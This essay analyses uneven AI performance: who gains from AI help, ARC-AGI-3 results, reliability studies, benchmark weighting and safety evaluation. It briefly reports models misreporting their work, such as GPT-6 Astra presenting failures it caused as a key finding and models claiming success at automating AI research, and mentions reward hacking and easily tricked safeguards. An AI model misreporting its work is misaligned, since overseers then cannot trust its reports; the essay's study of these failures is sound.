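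Beginners can gain a lot from AI without being able to check its work. In an invented example, a model's drafts average 70 out of 100. A beginner whose own work would score 40 gains an average of 30 points by copying them. An expert whose own work would score 75 loses an average of five points by copying, and gains only by checking the drafts. If half of them score 90 and half score 50, an expert who can tell them apart will use the good ones and write the rest alone, for an average of 82.5.

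This would explain why junior lawyers improved their drafts more than seniors did, but it doesn't explain the medical trial, where people could have gained enormously by copying the models' answers. The models did well when they received the complete scenario and a clear question, but the participants didn't provide these. The gain therefore depends on how good the output is when the user makes the request.

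If ease of checking were the main explanation, beginners should gain most when they can see whether the output works. We can compare the trials on this and on how much of the task someone else had already written out. None of the trials measured ease of checking, so the third column is only a rough judgment.

| Beginners and their work | Written task | Could a beginner check the result? | Effect of AI |
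|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, coding | Detailed | Partly, by running the code | +49 points |
| Consultants, prediction | Detailed | Hardly | +17 points |
| IT apprentices, advanced tasks | Detailed | Partly | +26 to 31 points |
| Junior lawyers, drafting patents | Detailed | Hardly | Larger gain than seniors |
| Novices, laboratory biology | Goals only | Partly, but slowly | No significant difference |
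| Public, medical conditions | Scenario, but people wrote their own questions | Hardly | Worse than usual methods |

The consultants' results fit the explanation, since GPT-4 helped them most with code that they could run and least with predictions. Ma's experiment suggests that predictions are harder to check because a high accuracy score can result from a mistake. But GPT-4 may also have helped most with code because it was strongest at that task or the consultants were weakest at it.

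The junior lawyers gained more than the seniors, even though it takes years to learn whether a patent's wording will hold up in court. This is a clear example of beginners benefiting from a model without being able to check its output. The laboratory novices provide weaker evidence that being able to check is not enough. They could see that their cells had died, but couldn't tell from this which step had gone wrong or what to ask next.

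The second column separates the trials better. Beginners gained a lot when experts had described the task in detail, and little or nothing when they had to work out what to ask. In the successful trials, the researchers had in effect named the task and supplied many of the facts. So AI may have replaced the expertise needed to do the work while still relying on the expertise of whoever wrote the assignment.

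This comparison also has weaknesses. The trials differ in their models, participants and scoring, and laboratory work requires manual skill that no chatbot can provide. The public had a description of the patient and could have pasted it into the chat, so having the facts doesn't mean users will pass them on. Ma's novices did paste in their assignment and mostly got complete work, but much of it was invalid.

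How easy the work is to check probably matters more after the first draft. Junior lawyers' drafts can improve on average even if one word in a draft makes the patent worthless, because that word may barely change the average score. A beginner with a good assignment may need little expert help when mistakes do little harm or are easy to see, but when a convincing mistake could do serious harm, someone who knows what to look for has to take the time to check.

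A single trial could test both explanations by giving beginners and experts the same jobs. Half would receive a complete assignment, and half would write their own request from a description of the situation. Some people in each half would also get a reliable checking tool. If the complete assignment closed most of the gap between beginners and experts, the experts' main advantage would be knowing what to ask. If the checking tool closed it, their main advantage would be recognising what was wrong.

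## Whether the weaknesses shrink as models improve

Most trials of user expertise tested models that companies have since replaced, so their results may not show what users need to contribute today. If newer models notice unstated conditions, ask better questions and catch their own mistakes, an expert's help becomes less necessary.

As models improve, they may stop making a known mistake but remain inconsistent. They may also become more capable and consistent but start making new kinds of mistakes. In 2026, some well-known failures disappeared within months, while consistency rose more slowly than accuracy. It is harder to tell whether new failures are replacing the old ones, because researchers keep looking for tasks that models can't do.

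### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 provides the clearest recent case of a weakness disappearing quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well machines learn unfamiliar tasks, introduced this test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. The player has to work out the rules and the goal from what happens next, then complete a series of levels. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so knowledge from text should help little.

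For each level that a model completes, the score compares the number of actions it took, *a*, with the number *h* that a typical successful person took:

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as a person to complete a level scores 25% on it. It scores zero on any level it doesn't complete, and later levels count for more.

In March 2026 the best of four leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The models must have failed to finish most of the levels, because slow play alone would not lower the score that far. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as people need, and a model that finished every level just within that limit would still score 4%.

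ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, which means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private games used for the official scores.

By November the best models had passed that level on the private games:

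| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the higher November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the setups. But Mowshowitz (2026) gives the standard scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, so the higher scores must come from a different setup.

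### What the two setups measure

The two setups use the same model but differ in what it can remember. OpenAI looked into this in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored badly. The standard harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and brief notes. When the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long conversations. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

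GPT-6 Astra showed a similarly large effect. It scored 62.7% in the standard setup at its highest reasoning setting, but 96.7% in the adapted setup even at its lowest, labelled "none". The information the model could carry forward evidently mattered more than how long it reasoned before each move.

Much of the remaining failure in the standard setup comes from lost context. After each move, the model loses access to what it has worked out, which would probably make a person play badly too.

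But the standard score still measures a useful skill, because the model can write notes for itself and must choose what it will need later. People face the same problem when they hand over a half-finished job. ARC Prize also defends the standard setup, arguing that it treats every company's model alike and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. The ranking depends on the setup, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in one and behind it in the other.

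Researchers can also adapt a harness by adding advice about the task. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build harnesses around a few public games and then tried them on others. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. That harness supplied a strategy that people had found useful for certain games. OpenAI's two settings contain no advice about games and are the ones it uses in its ordinary products, so the 99.9% is much better evidence about the model than the 97.1%.

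Measuring how much the models themselves improved requires comparing scores from the same setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that OpenAI's headline figure of 99.9% came from the adapted setup. Comparing it with July's 7.8% mixes the effects of a better model and a better memory. With the setup held constant, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in under eight weeks, which is still a very large gain.

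In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more actions than people even after they learned to solve the games. Models still cost more than people. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they tried and $5 more if they solved it.

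### Whether the weakness or only the test is gone

A company can make a weakness disappear from a test by training its model on thousands of similar tasks, and ARC Prize suspects that this happened with its earlier tests. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the best models scored 3.0% in May 2025 on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about coloured grids. GPT-6.2 reached 95.8% in November 2026. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to the right colour for each number although nobody had told it which colour each number stood for, so it had very probably seen a lot of ARC material in training.

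ARC Prize tried to prevent a repeat by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 very different from the public ones. A company could still generate a huge number of other games without instructions and train on those. Higher scores would then show that a company can train this weakness away, but not that models can handle unfamiliar tasks in general. Outsiders can't tell whether this explains a model's higher scores without knowing what it was trained on.

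It was a mistake to treat the early scores as a limit. In March 2026, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* said that poor results on interactive tests suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities", and noted that models remained below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. A low score shows what models can't do yet, but calling the gap fundamental also requires a reason why more training or a different harness couldn't close it.

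The weakness has disappeared only from the strongest models. In October, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and an updated DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%, respectively. Many people use cheaper models like these, so they may still encounter the weakness.

### Consistency has risen more slowly than accuracy

In earlier generations of models, increasing size didn't eliminate errors on easy questions. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared several families of models on questions ranked by how hard people find them. The models did better on questions people found easier, but even larger models with more training to follow instructions made mistakes on them, so users couldn't safely stop checking answers at any level of difficulty. When later models couldn't answer a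 question, they were also less likely to avoid it, as early models often had, and more likely to give a plausible wrong answer that was harder to notice.

Those models are long out of date, and by late 2026 how often a model guessed seemed to depend more on its training than on its size. There is also recent evidence on whether newer models make their easy mistakes less erratically.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents based on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each agent did 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, repeating every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. They combined the results into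 a reliability score between 0 and 1, designed so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise it.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but reliability rose only moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on research tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on the research tasks. Across both tests, the most accurate agent solved 80.0% of tasks and had a reliability score of 0.85, while an agent that solved only 27.6% had a score of 0.76.

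Some parts of reliability improved a good deal. Agents now cope well with failing tools, and the newest ones break fewer rules, although they still charge or refund wrong amounts. Their stated confidence also now matches their average success better. But on the research tasks, they didn't get better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An agent that claims 80% confidence on every task and gets 80% right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which answers to check. Rewording the instructions also still changed many agents' results.

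The way the researchers score consistency matters for how to read all this. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its tries at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)²

Consistency on a task is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose an old model solves 20 tasks out of 100 every time and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 20% and its average consistency is 1. A new model solves the same 20 every time, another 40 half the time, and never solves the rest. Its accuracy is 40%, but its average consistency is 0.6. Most users would still prefer the new model, because it does everything the old one did and sometimes more.

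The least accurate agent, which solved 16.7% of tasks, had an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that solved 71.1% had 0.71. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models know more ways to attempt a task and so vary more. That may be true, but a small model can also be consistent because it fails the same tasks every time. For users who need a task done correctly every time, pass^k is a better measure than outcome consistency.

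This objection has less force for the newest agents. Once an agent solves about 80% of tasks, further progress should mostly turn occasional successes into regular ones, which raises consistency. The lack of progress on the research tasks is therefore a warning, but it comes from only one test with a single harness, and ARC-AGI-3 showed that a harness can hide much of a model's ability.

The researchers list reasons for doubting their own conclusion. In Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, their plain-language account of an earlier version, they observe that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. On that assumption, getting from 90% to 99.9% takes twice as much work as getting from 90% to 99%. They also concede that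 reliability would stop mattering as a separate issue if accuracy became high enough, which for unattended work with high stakes they put at 99.9% to 99.999%. (That account gives consistency scores of 30% to 75%, which are too low. An error in the original formula gave a zero to every task with mixed results, and the team later corrected it.)

### Why scores on different tests rise together

Most test scores rise together as models improve, which one might not expect if uneven performance were permanent. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how different benchmarks rank the same models. A rank correlation of 1 means two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same field and still 0.68 for tests in different fields, such as mathematics and coding. This is why Epoch AI can merge about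 40 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis from around the release of Gemini 3, found that a single weighted combination of benchmark scores accounted for about half of the variation between models. Every benchmark had a positive weight, so models that did well on one tended to do well on the others.

This could have two explanations. In the analysis's "deep" world, one underlying ability drives all the scores, so a company that improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Children's height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated between the ages of two and sixteen, but growing taller doesn't teach anyone words. Both increase with age, just as most test scores increase with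 a model's release date. Epoch AI similarly warns that its own correlations are higher when the models come from many different years.

"Claudiness" is a second, much weaker pattern, in which Claude models of the time did unusually well on tasks that involve operating a computer and less well on vision and advanced mathematics. This matched what Anthropic was known to work on, so the analysis treats it as slight evidence for the contingent world, where each improvement takes specific work.

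ARC Prize's results show that a general trend can have large exceptions. GPT-5.6 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5.5 on ARC-AGI-2, by 92.5% to 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 it scored 7.8% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%. Different setups may explain some of this, but the reversal is large for two tests from the same organisation.

A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a gap, since two scores can be perfectly correlated while one stays 30 points below the other. The single scale ranks models against other models, and people don't fit on it, because an ordinary person can do well on visual puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* adds that the units of such an index depend on modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a ten-point gain near the top may not be the same improvement as a ten-point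 gain lower down.

The common trend is evidence against the idea that language models can't acquire particular skills. It is consistent with the weak skills improving too, though perhaps later and only if somebody works on them.

### The case that the weaknesses will last

Jeremy Howard, who helped develop an early method of training language models in 2018, said on the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* in March 2026 that they can't generalise far beyond what they have learned. A curve fitted to points on a graph follows them closely but shoots off in odd directions where there are none, and Howard thinks language models do the same in many more dimensions. Their training data covers so much that combining pieces of it can look very creative. But he says that in his own research he regularly sees a model go from being clever to misunderstanding the most basic facts of a problem. When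 he wants a design for something new, it gives him one for something that looks similar.

If Howard is right, better models will do more with familiar material but keep failing where the work is really new. He applied this view to mathematics too, where he had heard that AI was solving only problems that needed a mix of closely related, known ideas. That part looks much less plausible now, because OpenAI says that by July GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. One can still call such a proof a combination of known ideas, but that description also fits most of what mathematicians do. Unless the companies trained on similar games, the ARC-AGI-3 results also count against his view, since the benchmark's private games are designed to be new. His complaint about software design is harder to dismiss, because none of these tests measures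 software design.

In *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, a post from September 2026, Jay Kruer accepts the mathematical results but thinks they reveal little about other work. Kruer calls pure mathematics the best possible case for AI because a theorem states exactly what has to be proved and a program can check the proof. Most jobs have no written definition of success that is as precise, so a model may satisfy the instructions in a way that defeats their purpose, which researchers call reward hacking.

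Kruer argues that to prevent this, an expert has to specify the job rigorously, which can take more work than doing it. In chip design, he says, a typical project has about three engineers who specify and check for every one who designs. Few people are good both at their own field and at writing specifications, and the specification often changes as the work goes on. Reviewing the output instead doesn't help much, because people can't read as fast as models write. He expects unsupervised models to be useful mainly to firms that can tolerate failures, have narrow and well-guarded tasks, or already pay for rigorous specifications.

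Users will still have to explain part of a job to better models, because some facts exist only inside the firm. But Kruer seems to ask for more than people need. The accountant's colleague also gets a vague request, and manages by asking a question or remembering last year's table. How much users have to explain therefore depends on how well models can do the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 67% on the freelance jobs in SWE-Clar, which counts against the claim that only a rigorous specification will do, but the score is still too low to let the model work with a client unsupervised.

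Kruer also claims that models generalise only to tasks very close to those they trained on, and that small changes make them fail. The altered riddles support this for models from early 2026, but the new games in ARC-AGI-3 are evidence against it. He also points out that firms still hire weak software engineers, but this is little evidence for his claim, because engineers do more than write code and firms are slow to change how they hire. It is too early to say whether his forecast about firms is right.

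### The case that they will fade

The opposite view could be right even if models don't generalise like people, but companies would have to find each weakness and fix it with training, tools or better access to information. Each of these methods has worked at least once. Training helped a small model with the question about Alice's siblings, image-analysis code helped Claude Fable 5 with ActiveVision, and keeping its own reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra with ARC-AGI-3.

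GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in these games is also evidence against the argument that a model without context will be bad at gathering it. It started each game without being told the rules or the goal, and it worked out both by acting. ARC Prize reports that it kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand. In a separate test where it could run code, it began one maze game by writing a program to find its way. It then wrote others to deal with guards and patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen.

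However, games suit this approach unusually well because they respond immediately, the same action always has the same effect, and the player can see when a level is over. An agent that uses the wrong sales figures may never get feedback that reveals the mistake.

If this view is right, failures that people can reproduce and score should disappear within a few releases, and the failures that last should be ones that nobody measures or that give no quick feedback. ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 fit this prediction well, but letter counting fits it badly because it stayed a problem for years.

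Some optimistic predictions have failed as well. One was that making models larger would be enough. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did poorly on the original 2019 puzzles if they couldn't reason before answering, and that real progress came only with reasoning models. Another was that reliability would follow accuracy, but by mid-2026 it hadn't on the tests Rabanser and colleagues used.

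### From simple errors to taste

New failures would seem to replace old ones even if models were failing less often, because test makers look for tasks that models still fail. ARC Prize describes its tests as a measure of the gap that remains between AI and people, so it makes a new one whenever models solve the last. Google built Humanity's First Exam from the kinds of questions that models had got wrong. To find out whether failures are becoming rarer, researchers have to test each new model on the same tasks. Accuracy rose on the fixed tasks in the reliability study, so the total number of failures on those tasks fell.

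The failures that remain may still be of a different kind. Ethan Mollick, who co-wrote the 2023 consultant study, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he writes that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations" and has more to do with taste and judgment.

His best example is a website about a notoriously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Fable 5.2 researched the course, wrote about each of the 35 major works on the reading list and built the site. Mollick checked it himself and with other models and found no major errors. But he had asked for something fun, and the first version was a dull fifteen-week course with tests. When he asked for something beautiful, he got a children's game about ringing bells. Later the model confidently explained the rhythm of poems without considering what Auden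 had said about them. Mollick had to point out each problem, and the model then fixed it within minutes.

Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste, his own instructions or a difference of opinion. "Fun" is an underspecified request, but he had asked for a course that didn't punish the student, and most people would have known that weekly tests would feel like punishment.

The claim that simple errors are over is too broad. Two weeks later, the same model got credit for only 73.7% of the families of easy questions in Google's exam. The two results are compatible, because the exam consists largely of pictures and penalizes even a single mistake, while Mollick assigned long writing and coding projects and was there to correct the work. He is also one very experienced user who chose his own examples.

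If he is right about such projects, knowledgeable users will still matter, but they will spend less time catching false statements and more time noticing when accurate work is poor. A beginner might have accepted the dull version of the Auden site, since nothing in it was wrong. Automatic tests would probably have passed it too, so this weakness could last for a long time without lowering any model's score. Researchers could track it by giving each new model Mollick's original request and counting how many of his corrections it still needs.

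## What uneven performance implies for evaluation, use and safety

GPT-6.2 Astra supplied the main ideas for a spanning tree algorithm that people had sought for decades, yet it still gets some questions wrong that most people find easy. Some observers conclude that it can't really have understood the hard problem, while others treat the easy failures as slips. The disagreement matters in practice because employers and safety testers can try only a few tasks and must infer from them how the model will do on the rest.

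### Whether an easy failure discredits a hard success

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, makes the sceptical case in her Yale Review essay. One of her examples is a word problem from researchers at Apple. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 190, because the small kiwis still count. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with an added irrelevant detail like this one than on the originals.

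Mitchell thinks right answers can be misleading too. In 2018 researchers described a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs. It was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture included a ruler, because rulers appeared more often in pictures of malignant lesions. Its accuracy could easily have collapsed in a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion. Psychologists who study babies and animals spend years learning to design control experiments that rule out such shortcuts, and Mitchell complains that AI researchers have not generally adopted their methods. The riddles with the trick removed and the gift card version of the car wash question are controls of this kind.

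She argues that whatever internal models of the world these systems have are not like ours, which is a more modest claim than that they understand nothing. In 2022, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning made the much stronger claim that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence. Their claim no longer applies directly to the leading models, which also learn from images and from practice on tasks.

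The usual reply to the sceptics relies on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught escaped" is a grammatical sentence, but most readers lose track of it. With a pencil and a minute, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat caught the mouse and the mouse escaped. They know the rules, but their memory can't hold all the unfinished clauses at once.

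People also make errors that look absurd. In a 1981 experiment, psychologists asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, and most people answered "two", although they knew that the ark was Noah's. We don't conclude from this that they don't know the story.

People could use the distinction to excuse any failure if they didn't have to show the competence separately. With people this is easy, since one can ask them whose ark it was. In a similar check, GPT-4 could answer the control questions about Alice's family, so it had the skills that the sibling problem requires. But there is no comparable evidence that models have a hidden competence for the ActiveVision tracing tasks that they failed every time.

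Pointing out that people make mistakes too answers only part of Mitchell's argument, because she objects to how models fail as well as how often. People know roughly what mistakes other people tend to make, and they have developed routines to catch them, such as having a second person count the cash. Supervisors of a model have much less experience with its mistakes, and some of that experience goes out of date with the next release. However, some models make the same mistakes about soup and stoves as people do.

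How much a correct answer shows about a model's ability depends on the task. The models that had memorised famous riddles solved them but failed the altered versions, so their success showed little about reasoning. A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had found before, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. The model's reasons matter more in a diagnosis, because they determine whether it will also diagnose the next patient correctly.

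A model's success at a hard task therefore still counts even if the model fails an easy one. However, success at one task is much weaker evidence of how a model will perform on neighbouring tasks than it would be for a person.

### Putting a number on unevenness

At Google DeepMind, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure how uneven a model is. Scores on different tests aren't directly comparable, so they convert each one into a distance from human performance:

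*z* = (model's score − people's average) / people's standard deviation

The method limits *z* to between −3 and 3 so that one extreme result can't dominate. The "jaggedness index" is the standard deviation of a model's *z* values. People also perform unevenly, but the method treats their performance as even. A model that beats people or falls short of them by the same margin on every task therefore has an index of zero.

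Their worked example uses a maths competition and a set of visual puzzles:

| | Maths, *z* | Visual puzzles, *z* | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model looks smoother, but much of the change may come from the tests. The maths competition has only 15 questions, so even a perfect score gives a *z* of 2.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore improve by at most 0.5 on the maths, but by 2.6 on the puzzles. The index also depends on the comparison group. The maths scores are compared with those of experts. Against ordinary adults, Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably reach the cap of 3, which would raise its index from 1.5 to 2.0. Morris and colleagues present the figures only as an illustration, and both models date from 2025.

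### Why a good average can mislead

Most buyers see an average score, and an average depends on how often each kind of task appears in the test. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, analyses what happens when an organisation's own work has a different mix. In the simplest version, let *eᵢ* be the model's error rate on tasks of type *i*, *bᵢ* the share of such tasks in the benchmark and *uᵢ* their share in the organisation's work. The benchmark error is the sum of *bᵢeᵢ*, and the error in use is the sum of *uᵢeᵢ*, so

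error in use − benchmark error = Σ (*uᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × *eᵢ*

Suppose a model gets 1% of routine tasks and 40% of unusual ones wrong. If 90% of a benchmark's tasks are routine and the rest are unusual, its error rate on the benchmark is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%. In an office where half the work is unusual, the same model gets 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.5% of tasks wrong. The mix of tasks affects the overall error rate only because the model's error rate differs between routine and unusual tasks.

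A benchmark can therefore rank models in the wrong order for a particular buyer. A rival model that gets 8% of both kinds of task wrong scores worse on this benchmark, but is better for anyone for whom more than about 18% of tasks are unusual. The benchmark can also understate the value of improvements. Halving the errors on unusual tasks lowers the benchmark error by two percentage points and the office's by ten. Gans recommends that organisations consider auditing their own mix of tasks before they commit to a system, and that providers publish scores by type of task so that customers can apply their own weights.

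The effect can also appear on well-known benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index for two leading models of autumn 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). A software firm that looked only at the overall score might have picked the model that was weaker at software engineering.

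Correct weights still leave out the user. The formula assumes that the model makes errors on each kind of task as often in use as in the test, but in the medical trial, the models named a relevant condition far more often when researchers gave them the full scenario than people did when they used the same models. If *e′ᵢ* is the error rate with real users, the whole gap is

Σ (*uᵢ* − *bᵢ*) × *eᵢ* + Σ *uᵢ* × (*e′ᵢ* − *eᵢ*)

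If vague requests raise the office's errors on routine tasks from 1% to 10%, its overall error rate rises from 20.5% to 25%. Morris and colleagues similarly distinguish the unevenness that benchmarks measure from the unevenness that users perceive, which depends partly on how well they write prompts. A large gap between the two can mean that the software is hard to use or that the benchmark contains the wrong tasks.

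### How models did on Epoch AI's own work

An organisation can avoid the weighting problem by testing models on its own jobs. Epoch AI did this in autumn 2026, with 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI graded the results by hand, using the standards it applies to its employees.

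*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the requirements in the October round. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index.

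A model can score 65% without being able to do two thirds of the job, because the requirements it meets may be the easy ones. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these results if a person had submitted it.

In many of the failures, the model judged quality poorly. In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Claude Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models could suggest promising research directions but had more trouble designing feasible experiments. They generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

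Missing context can explain some of this, since new employees also take time to learn what their employer considers a good chart. It doesn't explain the failure in the pilot experiment, because GPT-6 Astra had set the budget itself and could see the empty answers. Mollick saw the same weakness in his Auden project, where Claude Fable 5.2 found none of the problems on its own.

No model met the standard, but the test excluded at least one job that a model can do. Epoch had removed the task of making basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. With only one attempt at each of 11 tasks, the test also can't distinguish a model that is unable to do a task from one that does it inconsistently.

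Hall and Myers (2026) report a similar result in political science in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*. The newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist but mostly failed to choose better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's taste in experiments already exceeds an expert baseline, so whether AI has better taste than experts may depend on the field and on how researchers score taste.

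### Why a failed safety test proves little

An employer wants to know how a model usually performs, whereas a safety tester also needs to know whether anyone could get it to do something dangerous. Elicitation means using prompts, tools or training to get a model to show what it can do. A weak result may mean only that the tester did it badly. Changing two settings almost tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and expert advice more than doubled the number of proof tasks that GPT-5.6 Terra solved. If those tests had measured a dangerous ability, a tester using a plain prompt and the standard harness would have missed most of it.

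Repeating a test helps, but less than one might expect. Suppose a tester makes a dangerous request 300 times and the model never succeeds. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of this result would still be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the test can't quite rule out a 1% rate, at which a malicious user making 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success. This calculation assumes that the user writes prompts no better than the tester's. The user could improve their chances by trying other wordings, but they would also have to recognise the one good answer among 299 bad ones, which may take expertise they don't have.

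Safeguards are also uneven. Mitchell observes that people can easily trick models into giving out information they were trained to withhold. Testing a model with one wording of a forbidden request therefore shows little about how it will respond to other wordings, just as one version of the sibling problem showed little about GPT-4.

A strong result can overstate a model's ability if it depends on an expert's help. For example, testing Claude Opus 4.6 in the harness with a built-in strategy for certain ARC-AGI-3 games measures the designers' knowledge together with the model's ability. The need for an expert is only partly reassuring for safety, because once an expert publishes a working prompt or code, many people who couldn't have written it can copy it.

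### A model alone, with a novice and with an expert

Safety tests can measure what a model does by itself, what a beginner can do with it, or what a specialist can do with it. These results can differ greatly, and each is relevant to different risks.

What a model can do alone matters most for accidents without supervision and for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against people's wishes and they can't stop it. It also matters for whether AI could improve itself without human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports early results from a test in which models had to discover a new training method. The benchmark was a method from a recent paper by human researchers that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of its performance gain, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The article's subtitle,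 "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests that here too the models judged their own work badly.

The risk of misuse by people who want to do harm but lack the skill depends partly on how much a model helps a novice. The trial of laboratory biology measured this directly and found no significant difference on the core tasks with models from mid-2025. Testing a model alone on biology questions can't replace such a trial, because a beginner still has to know what to ask and which reagent to order.

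How much a model helps experts matters for groups that are already capable, such as a government's hackers or an AI company's researchers. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a pilot of one way to measure this. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. It covered only one task, with a result that is easy to measure.

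A model can perform poorly alone and well with an expert. Suppose a harmful plan has five independent steps, and a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of the first four and 5% of the time on the last. It completes the whole plan in 0.99⁴ × 0.05, or about 5%, of attempts. Perfecting the four strong steps would hardly change this, but raising the success rate on the weak step to 50% would bring the total to 48%. If an expert completes the weak step instead, the plan succeeds 96% of the time without any improvement in the model.

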